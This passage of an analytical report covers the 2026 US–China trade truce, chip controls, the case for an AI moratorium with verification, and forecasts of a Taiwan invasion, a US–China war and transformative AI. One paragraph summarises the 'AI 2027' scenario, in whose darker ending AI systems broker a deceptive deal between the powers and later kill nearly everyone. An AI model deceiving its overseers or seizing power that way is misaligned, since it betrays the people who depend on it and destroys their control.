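Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington announced its new rule on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres. China's commerce ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). But on 24 November, the ministry extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January. China chose not to escalate even though it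 had leverage as the main supplier of these materials, with 99% of the world's new low-purity gallium.

From 29 December, China will also require permits to export certain walking robots, their key parts and software, and it may later restrict some AI and biotechnology products, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investment site that cites Reuters. US officials are planning new tariffs on China and other trading partners, and members of Congress are close to a deal to ban Chinese cars.

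The other main terms of the truce expire on 10 January. A new Congress takes over a week earlier, with Democrats in control of both chambers after the November elections. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, expects the Democrats to press for stricter chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. He told CNA that "the window to really preserve this detente is closing". Trump could veto a bill, but Congress can attach chip rules to spending laws he needs.

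The next chance to extend the truce in person is the Group of 20 (G20) summit on 14 and 15 December, at Trump's golf resort near Miami. Washington has cut back the rest of the agenda, so the summit is largely a setting for Trump and Xi to meet, and they are likely to discuss tariffs, AI rules and Taiwan. Trump has said that Xi will come, but on 4 December he told reporters only that China would be represented "in some way", according to *Τραμπ*, a report on the Greek news site myportal.gr.

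### Managing the rivalry or postponing the fight

On the optimistic reading, the leaders are building habits and institutions that will outlast their friendship. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told CBS News that the working-level and military talks suggest an effort to make stability more durable. Both governments' behaviour in November gives this some support. In 2026 China answered a new American export rule with a warning and kept exporting its minerals, whereas a comparable rule in 2025 led within weeks to Chinese controls that threatened factories around the world.

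Others think the talks are only putting off a confrontation. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, said in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) that Xi's goal was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". By this account, the delay gives China time to develop its own chips. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group said in the same article that the United States had gained nothing strategically. Some American officials may also be buying time while the United States looks for other sources of rare earths.

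The two readings share most of the facts but differ on what happens when the leaders stop meeting. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that summits become valuable when they build enough institutional capacity that presidents no longer have to step into every dispute. That is a good test, and the truce does not pass it yet. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump will leave office almost a year before 2030.

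If the presidents renewed the truce two months at a time, they would need 18 more extensions to reach the end of 2029. Even if each had a 95% chance of success, the chance that all 18 would succeed would be only about 40%. Longer extensions would improve the odds. The end of the truce would bring back tariffs and mineral controls, not war, but it would leave the two countries with fewer friendly contacts to use in a crisis over something else.

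Delay helps a lot if the danger passes with time, for example if both countries learn that AI gives neither a decisive advantage. It helps much less if one country is pulling ahead, because friendly summits do not remove the motive for preventive war from the country falling behind. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China". Mueller recommends this kind of reassurance, but it came two weeks after a rule designed to hold back China's AI companies.

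### Why AI is hard to limit by treaty

None of the 2026 agreements limits what either country may build. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that some technologies are hard to limit this way because of two factors: how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is built into a country's armed forces and economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to examine them closely. If the technology is everywhere, close inspection exposes secrets unrelated to the treaty. A technology with both problems falls into what they call a "dead zone" for arms control.

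Limits on AI could be hard to verify without exposing secrets. To check that a data centre was not training a forbidden model, an inspector might need to see its code and training records. These could reveal a company's most valuable methods or a weakness in a weapon that uses the same software.

Checking a sample of chips would be less intrusive. Suppose a country declared 100,000 chips and secretly used 5% of them for a banned project. If inspectors picked 59 at random and could reliably tell what each had been used for, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one from the banned project. Sampling works only for chips the inspectors know about, so Beijing would first have to reveal China's large stock of smuggled chips.

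The limit would also have to keep changing. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given model by two-thirds each year, a project that needed 90,000 chips today would need 10,000 in two years. Inspectors would have to search smaller and smaller sites, or the two governments would have to restrict research as well as hardware.

Vaynman and Volpe's idea of an "AI cartel" avoids some of this. In a cartel, the leading powers cooperate to keep a dangerous technology from others while still competing with each other. The United States and the Soviet Union, though enemies, did this with nuclear weapons. They backed the 1968 treaty against the spread of these weapons and, after India's first nuclear test in 1974, worked with other suppliers to restrict nuclear exports. An AI cartel would not need inspectors inside American and Chinese laboratories, because each side could watch what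 the other sold or published.

Trump has described the United States and China as the only leading players in AI, which suggests he might like the idea of a cartel. China would find it harder to accept, because the poorer countries it has courted with open models would see a cartel as a betrayal. A cartel might keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, but it would leave the contest between the two countries unchanged and do nothing to reassure a Chinese government that feared an American breakthrough.

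### When a moratorium would suit both sides

A moratorium would address that fear directly by stopping both countries from building superintelligence. If it served each country's own interests, neither would have to trust the other's goodwill. A simple model shows when it would serve both.

Suppose that winning the race is worth *W* to a country and losing it is worth *L*. The country wins with probability *p*. There is also a chance *d* that superintelligence ends in a disaster that leaves both countries with nothing. If a moratorium is worth *M*, the country prefers it to racing when

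*M* > (1 − *d*)[*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L*]

As an illustration with invented values, suppose winning the race is worth 100 (*W*), losing it is worth 20 (*L*), a moratorium is worth 50 (*M*), and the United States has a 60% chance of winning. If racing carried no risk of disaster, it would be worth 68 to the United States and 52 to China. China prefers the moratorium once that risk (*d*) is above about 4%, but the United States does so only above about 26%, because the country that is ahead has more to give up.

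Even then, either country might cheat. If *d* is 30% and an undetected cheat is sure to win, cheating in secret is worth 70, compared with 50 for the moratorium. If getting caught only restarts the race, the United States would prefer to comply once its chance of getting caught reached about 89%. For China the threshold is 60%, because a restarted race would be worse for it. Once *d* passes 50%, complying is better whatever the chance of getting caught, because even certain victory is worth less than the moratorium.

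So verification matters most in the middle range, where both governments want a moratorium but neither would comply without monitoring. Trump calls AI "almost completely good", which implies a very low *d*. A frightening accident could raise his estimate or his successor's. Some members of Congress are already convinced of the danger, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence and says action cannot wait until 2027.

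Both governments would also have to share the fear. If Washington estimated *d* at 40% and Beijing estimated it at 2%, Beijing would sign an agreement only to slow the Americans down.

### Would China comply?

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that is generally sceptical of arms control, argues that China would not comply with limits on AI. If so, a moratorium would bind only the United States and could let China take the lead.

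China's record gives some grounds for suspicion. In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither country would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Chinese hacking of American companies fell for a while, but in 2018 a senior official at the NSA, America's electronic spying agency, said China was well outside the agreement. Under the current truce, China is on course to buy the soybeans it promised for 2026, but it has bought only a fraction of the other farm goods it promised, and rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war.

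China can also question whether the United States will keep its agreements. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying, and Beijing says the November chip rule broke an understanding reached only weeks earlier. Any agreement Trump signs may also face a hostile Congress or a new president.

This much distrust rules out a moratorium that relies on promises, but not one with inspections that each side could act on. The Soviet Union cheated on the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and largely kept to the 1987 missile treaty, which had them. American and Chinese negotiators have not yet set a date for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods, and they are far from discussing inspections of AI laboratories.

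## What forecasters expect before 2030 and how far to trust them

Most numerical forecasts of conflict concern a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and estimates for the years up to 2030 run as high as 43%. Far fewer forecasts cover a war between the United States and China, and the best-documented one is five years old.

Metaculus and Good Judgment Open are websites that combine probabilities submitted by volunteers. On a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 9 cents amounts to a forecast of 9%. Traders use real money on Polymarket and play money on Manifold. Sentinel is a small team of forecasters that publishes a weekly bulletin on global catastrophic risks.

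### Forecasts of an invasion of Taiwan

One of the largest groups of forecasters answered *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?*, a question posted by the Metaculus user casens (2022). In mid-November 2025, 886 forecasters put the chance of an invasion by 2028 at 10%, down from 15% two months earlier. The shorter time remaining explains only about one percentage point of that fall, so forecasters had become less worried.

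"By 2028" evidently means by 1 January 2028, since the version for 2025 had already closed with a "No" by September 2025. The 10% therefore covers about 25 months and excludes 2028 and 2029. An invasion counts only if China sends at least 1,000 troops to Taiwan to bring the main island under its rule. A blockade or the seizure of Kinmen would not count.

The play-money Manifold market *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* has the same rules but a later deadline. It has traded at 32% and, apparently later, at 35%, with about 1,000 traders by April 2026. If both the 35% and the Metaculus 10% were right, the chance of an invasion in 2028 or 2029, given none before, would be about 28%, a steep rise from 10% over the preceding two years. *Will China invade Taiwan*, a page from Improve the News, quotes an undated Metaculus figure of 26% by 2030, which would imply a smaller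 rise.

On 11 April 2026, Polymarket's traders saw a 4% chance of an invasion by the end of June, 7% by September and 9% by December, according to Project Muninn's *Recent PLA Military Activity* (2026). The June and September deadlines have passed without an invasion.

At the low end, a participant in the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting site, put the chance of China invading Taiwan's main island in the six months to late April 2026 at 1%. The forecaster cited reports that China had purged generals with experience of Taiwan. This is one person's view, which RAND does not endorse.

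McGuire and Ottinger's *Formosa* reports that about 800 forecasters put the chance of an invasion of Taiwan within ten years at 37%. McGuire, who did the analysis and has a strong record on Metaculus, thought 25% was a better estimate.

The last column of the table spreads each forecast evenly over its period, so that forecasts with different deadlines are comparable.

| Source | Date of forecast | Deadline | Forecasters | Chance of invasion | Equivalent chance per year |
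|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | October 2025 | 29 April 2026 | 1 | 1% | 2% |
| Crowd quoted by McGuire and Ottinger | About 2025 | Ten years later | About 800 | 37% | 4.5% |
| Metaculus question by casens | November 2025 | 1 January 2028 | 886 | 10% | 5% |
| Manifold | About April 2026 | 1 January 2030 | About 1,000 | 35% | 11% |
| Sentinel | March 2025 | 2030 | Unstated | 43% | 11% |
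| Polymarket, via Project Muninn | April 2026 | 31 December 2026 | Unstated | 9% | 12% |

Much of the difference between 1% and 43% comes from the forecasts' different deadlines. The remaining gap, between about 2–5% and 11–12% a year, is still large.

### Where the 43% comes from

In a comment on the Manifold market, a trader quoted Sentinel's 43% forecast, with a range of 20% to 70%, and linked to Sentinel's bulletin for the tenth week of 2025, in early March. The figure is now 21 months old. It is the probability of an *attempt* to invade by 2030, and the quoted passage does not give a minimum number of troops or the number of forecasters.

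It also dates from an anxious time, when traders on the same page were arguing that Washington was betraying its allies and appeasing Russia over Ukraine, and that this would encourage China to try something similar. Since then, US intelligence has said that Beijing has no current plan to invade in 2027, and Trump and Xi have met several times. A forecaster today would probably give a lower estimate.

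Sentinel's figures can come from very few people. For one forecast in autumn 2025, it published the five individual estimates behind a combined 3.3%: 0.5%, 2%, 4%, 4% and 20%. Their ordinary average is 6.1%, nearly twice as high. The combined figure matches the geometric mean of the odds, which is also a reasonable method and gives less weight to a single high estimate.

Markets can distort small probabilities for a different reason. On Polymarket in April, a bet against an invasion in 2026 cost about 91 cents and would pay a dollar at the end of the year. A trader who thought the true chance of an invasion was 5%, rather than 9%, could expect a profit of 4.4% for tying up money for almost nine months. That return is hardly worth the trouble, so the implied chance of an invasion can stay too high. There is some sign of this in Polymarket's prices. The June contract implied a risk of about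 17% a year and the December contract 12%, although nothing about the Taiwan Strait made the spring so much more dangerous than the autumn.

Play money removes that problem and creates another, since a wrong bet on Manifold costs nothing that the trader can spend elsewhere.

### Blockades, clashes and a war between the powers

In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a full-scale Chinese blockade of Taiwan a 40% chance before 2030, higher than the chance they gave an invasion. This report counts a blockade by warships as limited force, so their forecast implies at least a 40% chance of open conflict. But only 90 people had answered the blockade question, about a tenth as many as had answered the invasion question. The blockade forecast also did not change between September and November, while the invasion forecast fell by a third. The news may have affected only the risk of invasion,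 but it is at least as likely that few people were updating their blockade forecasts.

On a separate Metaculus question, 59 people gave a 13% chance that China would control at least half of Taiwan before 2030. If they put the chance of an invasion at around 26%, they presumably expected an invasion to fail about half the time, or more often if some of them were also allowing for a peaceful takeover.

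Smaller clashes are harder to define. Good Judgment Open's *Will there be a lethal confrontation between the national military forces* (2025) asked whether a clash between Chinese and Taiwanese forces, including coast guards and militia, would kill at least two people before 1 October 2026. In January 2026 the crowd put the probability at 16%, down five points in a month. A ramming that drowned two sailors would probably have counted, although ramming falls below the threshold for open conflict.

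The best-documented forecasts of a direct fight between American and Chinese forces date from December 2021. The forecaster Ryan Beck reported that the Metaculus community gave an 8% chance of a deadly US–China clash with gunfire or explosives before 2024, which did not happen, and a 22% chance of a US–China war by 2035. If the risk of war were the same every year, 22% by 2035 would mean a little under 6% for the three years from now to the end of 2029. This estimate does not account for what forecasters have learned since 2021.

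Another method is to multiply the chance of an invasion by the chance that the United States would fight. Metaculus forecasters put the second chance at 62%, according to McGuire and Ottinger. McGuire lowered it to 50% because the Trump administration seemed less willing to fight for other countries. He went no lower because China might start by striking American bases and force the United States to fight. In about 2021, UnHerd reported a median estimate of 83% from six superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events.

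The Metaculus invasion rate of 5% a year comes to about 14% by the end of 2029. Multiplying this by the 62% chance that the two powers fight if there is an invasion gives a 9% chance that they fight over one. The same calculation gives 3% with the RAND forecaster's rate and McGuire's 50%, and about 19% with Manifold's price and the 62%. Some of these fights would end before 1,000 soldiers died, which would lower the chance of war as defined here. A war could also start in other ways, such as after a blockade or a naval accident, which would raise it.

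McGuire also gave a US–China war over Taiwan a 5% chance of becoming nuclear. He multiplied the crowd's 37% chance of invasion by his own 50% chance of intervention and by that 5%, for about a 0.9% chance of nuclear war over Taiwan within ten years. With his own 25% chance of invasion, the result would be about 0.6%.

Forecasts of sabotage are rarer still. On 20 April 2026, Sentinel gave a 14% chance that a cyberattack or campaign would cause more than $15 billion of damage within a year (Sempere, 2026). That figure includes attacks by criminals and any government, so the chance of an equally damaging Chinese or American operation against the other's AI projects must be lower.

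### When might transformative AI arrive?

Forecasts of AI have changed much faster than forecasts of war. On 5 November 2026, METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

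Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027". All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it only a 50% chance before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

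Sentinel has moved too, from 2031 to about 2028 for superhuman AI, as reported by Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

Others think the AI Futures Project went too far. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. Unless someone slows development, he would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more sceptical. He argues that tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that in real work at OpenAI and Google, AI handles much shorter tasks than the popular forecasts assume. He says the gap widened between June and October 2026. But he uses hardly any data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so he and METR could both be right about the firms they looked at.

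The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, gives far later dates. Assuming AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation this century, the panel's median expert forecast that it would do so in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

The forecasts differ by two decades partly because they define the milestone differently. A system could replace AI researchers and still do worse than good professionals in one other job, which would be enough to delay the panel's milestone. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's report. But forecasters still disagree widely about how quickly progress in AI research would spread to everything else. A forecaster can give an early date a 10% chance and still have a late median, so the panel's median of 2047 does not mean it ruled out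 2029.

### What the scenarios assume about conflict

The original "AI 2027" scenario, published in April 2025, depicts much hostility but no war between the United States and China. China steals a leading American model early in 2027. Washington responds with cyberattacks on the top Chinese developer but does little damage. American officials consider attacking Chinese data centres and Chinese leaders consider moving against Taiwan, but neither does. In both of the story's endings, AI systems help the two governments reach a deal. In the darker ending, the deal is a trick, and the AI systems later kill nearly everyone.

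The best-known story about a fast AI race predicts sabotage and then a settlement, rather than a US–China war. But it is not strong evidence for peace, because it depends on one particular sequence of events. If a plot has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole plot has about an 11% chance of happening.

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, offers five scenarios with two endings each to help policymakers test their plans. The scenarios vary in how quickly AI research becomes automated and whether one actor dominates it. In "Plateau", AI hits technical limits. Talk of an arms race fades because defence analysts on both sides decide that AI will not give a decisive military edge, but the trade war continues.

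One ending of "Plateau" is calm. In the other, a late breakthrough spreads through freely available models, and hackers use them to attack companies and local governments. Relations between the great powers worsen, and each tends to ignore attacks on its rivals. NATO expands its cyber defence centre, and the United States, the European Union and China pass matching laws against publishing very large models. In these scenarios, serious conflict can occur without superintelligence, but slower progress does not lead to war.

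"Plateau" has already failed on timing, because it has progress levelling off by late 2026, when forecasters were rushing to bring their dates forward. "AI 2027" erred in the other direction. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. By November, the same group calculated that the speedup of research by AI was five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. These findings can both be right, because test scores can lag the scenario even when automation is ahead of it.

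### Combining the two kinds of forecast

Let A stand for the arrival before 2030 of transformative AI, meaning AI that can replace top experts in most intellectual work. The chance of a US–China war by then is

P(war) = P(A) × P(war given A) + P(not A) × P(war given not A)

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that A, the arrival of such AI, has a 50% chance, and that the chance of war is 4% if A happens and 2% if it does not. The total chance of war is then 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 2% = 3%, one percentage point higher than if such AI were certain not to arrive.

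Changing the inputs shows which of them matters.

| P(A) | P(war given A) | P(war given not A) | P(war) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 2% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 4% | 2% | 2.2% |
| 90% | 4% | 2% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 12% | 2% | 7.0% |
| 50% | 4% | 6% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 12% | 2% | 3.0% |
| 90% | 12% | 2% | 11.0% |

Moving P(A) from 10% to 90%, a range that covers most of the dispute about AI timelines, adds only 1.6 points to the risk of war if AI doubles that risk. Raising the chance of war given A from 4% to 12% adds four points. Timelines matter a great deal only when AI makes war several times more likely, as in the last two rows. How governments would respond to AI is therefore a more important unknown here than when it will arrive, but most public argument is about timing, and hardly anyone publishes forecasts of how governments would respond.

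The 4% is an average over different arrival dates. The risk would be lower after a late arrival, which would leave little time for a war before the deadline. For example, if early and late arrivals were equally likely, a 6% risk after an early one and a 2% risk after a late one would average 4%.

The formula can also count a war caused by the AI race under "not A". In the main theory of how AI could cause a war, a state attacks before its rival gets transformative AI. If the attack works, or if fighting over Taiwan cuts off the supply of chips, such AI may not arrive before 2030. So the one-point difference in the example doesn't measure how much the race adds to the danger. To measure that, forecasters would have to compare a world with the race to one without it, or at least estimate how likely war is if leaders come to *believe* that transformative AI is close.

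Even a good conditional forecast does not show cause and effect. In Metaculus' *China Disavows Force in Taiwan Reunification?*, 19 forecasters gave an invasion a 10% chance if China renounced force and 41% if it did not. A promise from Beijing would not necessarily cut the risk by three-quarters, because a government that made it would probably have been less inclined to invade anyway.

Small differences between conditional forecasts can also come from one person. In the April bulletin described by Sempere, Sentinel put the chance of an American civil war by 2030 at 2% if a disputed change to presidential elections took effect, and 1.6% if it did not. Most of that gap came from one forecaster, whose estimate was 7% with the change and 2.5% without it. A published difference between 4% and 2% for a US–China war could also depend on a single forecaster.

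### Few wars to learn from

Careful forecasters usually start with a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and then adjust for what is special about the case. One of UnHerd's superforecasters noted that if an invasion of Taiwan had a 50% chance in any five-year period, the chance of 70 years without one would be about one in 16,000. The absence of an invasion over that time rules out very high estimates for an ordinary five-year period, but is little help in choosing between 5% and 15%.

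A simple rule named after the mathematician Laplace gives a starting point. If something has not happened in *n* years, the chance that it happens in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). China has not invaded Taiwan's main island in the 77 years since 1949, so the chance for the next three years is 3/81, or 3.7%. American and Chinese forces have not fought each other since 1953, which gives 3.9% for a war between them. But the rule doesn't specify a starting year, and counting from the founding of the People's Republic in 1949 includes the Korean War, which raises the estimate to about 7%.

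The cases also differ from one another. In 1950 China had no nuclear weapons and no trade with America worth protecting. Forecasters who look only at nuclear-armed rivals have more relevant cases but far fewer of them. McGuire and Ottinger also point out that most wars are small and a few are enormous. Decades of minor clashes therefore reveal little about the worst case.

With so few wars, good forecasters are nearly impossible to tell from bad ones. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If there is no war by 2030, a forecast of 3% scores 0.0009 and a forecast of 9% scores 0.0081. Both scores are excellent, although the second forecaster thought war three times as likely. Peace until 2030 would favour the first forecaster by odds of only 1.07 to one. If one forecaster puts the risk of war at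 1% a year and another at 3%, it would take almost 150 years of peace to favour the lower estimate by 20 to one.

### Deadlines that have passed

Some warnings about Taiwan have already passed their dates. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?*, from the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, lists several. In 2022 Admiral Mike Gilday of the US Navy said the window for an invasion could open that year or in 2023. Oriana Skylar Mastro, a political scientist, said that year she was completely certain that force of "some sort" would be used by 2027. That deadline is still open, but "some sort" is so vague that people may never agree on whether she was right.

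The numerical forecasts are easier to check. UnHerd's six superforecasters gave a median probability of 14%, with a range from 8% to 23%, to a conflict between China and Taiwan that killed at least 100 people before 2026. The Metaculus community gave 21% to a deadly clash between the two before 2024. Neither happened, but this does not show that the forecasters were wrong, because events with a 14% or 21% chance usually do not happen. If every such forecast for the next 20 years also ended in "No", the forecasters would start to look too worried.

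Sentinel's record on other subjects shows how little a single result proves. In early 2025, it gave a 52% chance that the war in Ukraine would end before 2026, but the war continued. In April 2026, it gave the Democrats a 41% chance of winning the Senate, and they won it. Only a long series of such forecasts could reveal a bias. The Ukraine bulletin also followed good practice by asking whether a conflict between Russia and Britain or France would kill at least ten military personnel by the end of 2025, rather than asking about "World War Three". The team put the chance at 5%.

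### Why a good record on AI does not carry over

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to score, and the people usually considered the best forecasters have done badly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected the advances those executives promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well. Todd was also too cautious, having suggested that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, when they reached 94% by September.

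This is a good reason to doubt the Forecasting Research Institute's late dates, since superforecasters made up part of that panel, but not a good reason to raise estimates of war. AI forecasters get new results every month, and the trends have been fairly steady for several years, so people who extrapolated them did well. Forecasters have no similar trend to extrapolate for a war, which depends on a few leaders making a decision that no American and Chinese leaders have made since 1950.

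On geopolitics, superforecasters may even be more reliable than AI company executives. They earned their name largely by predicting geopolitical events, where the executives have no comparable record. An executive who correctly foresaw the pace of coding models may know nothing useful about Xi's views on a blockade. And although superforecasters expected AI advances too late, that does not mean they underestimate the danger of war. They could easily be overestimating it.

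### Many forecasts, little independent evidence

Most of the recent changes to AI timelines rest on METR's report, so several groups changing their minds in the same month is weaker evidence than if each had reached its view independently. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and how the company then removed the most important evidence from the published version because it could help competitors. Outside readers therefore cannot check the central estimate. The circle of people discussing it is also small. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and has warned of extreme superintelligence within a year, is married to Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who has warned of a possible catastrophe within six months.

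Taiwan forecasts have the same weakness, because they draw on one another and on the same evidence. Manifold's traders use Metaculus's rules and quote figures from both Metaculus and Sentinel. McGuire and Ottinger argue for taking the crowd's 37% seriously partly because of the American report that Xi wanted his forces ready by 2027, which has also shaped many other estimates. If that report has been widely misunderstood, as some analysts argue, many forecasts share the error.

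Forecasts can also change what they predict. Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, complains that talk of an invasion in 2027 distorts priorities and causes needless panic. But such talk may also have helped deter an attack. If American officials sent more weapons to Taiwan because they feared an attack in 2027, and Xi decided to wait as a result, the forecast would turn out wrong because people had believed it. It could equally have made war more likely, if Beijing saw the extra weapons as a step towards Taiwan's independence.

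The AI Futures Project says its dates hold only if nobody deliberately slows down. Its November forecast could help cause such a slowdown. It could also convince a Chinese official that his country has a year left to act, which would raise the chance of war that other forecasters are trying to estimate.
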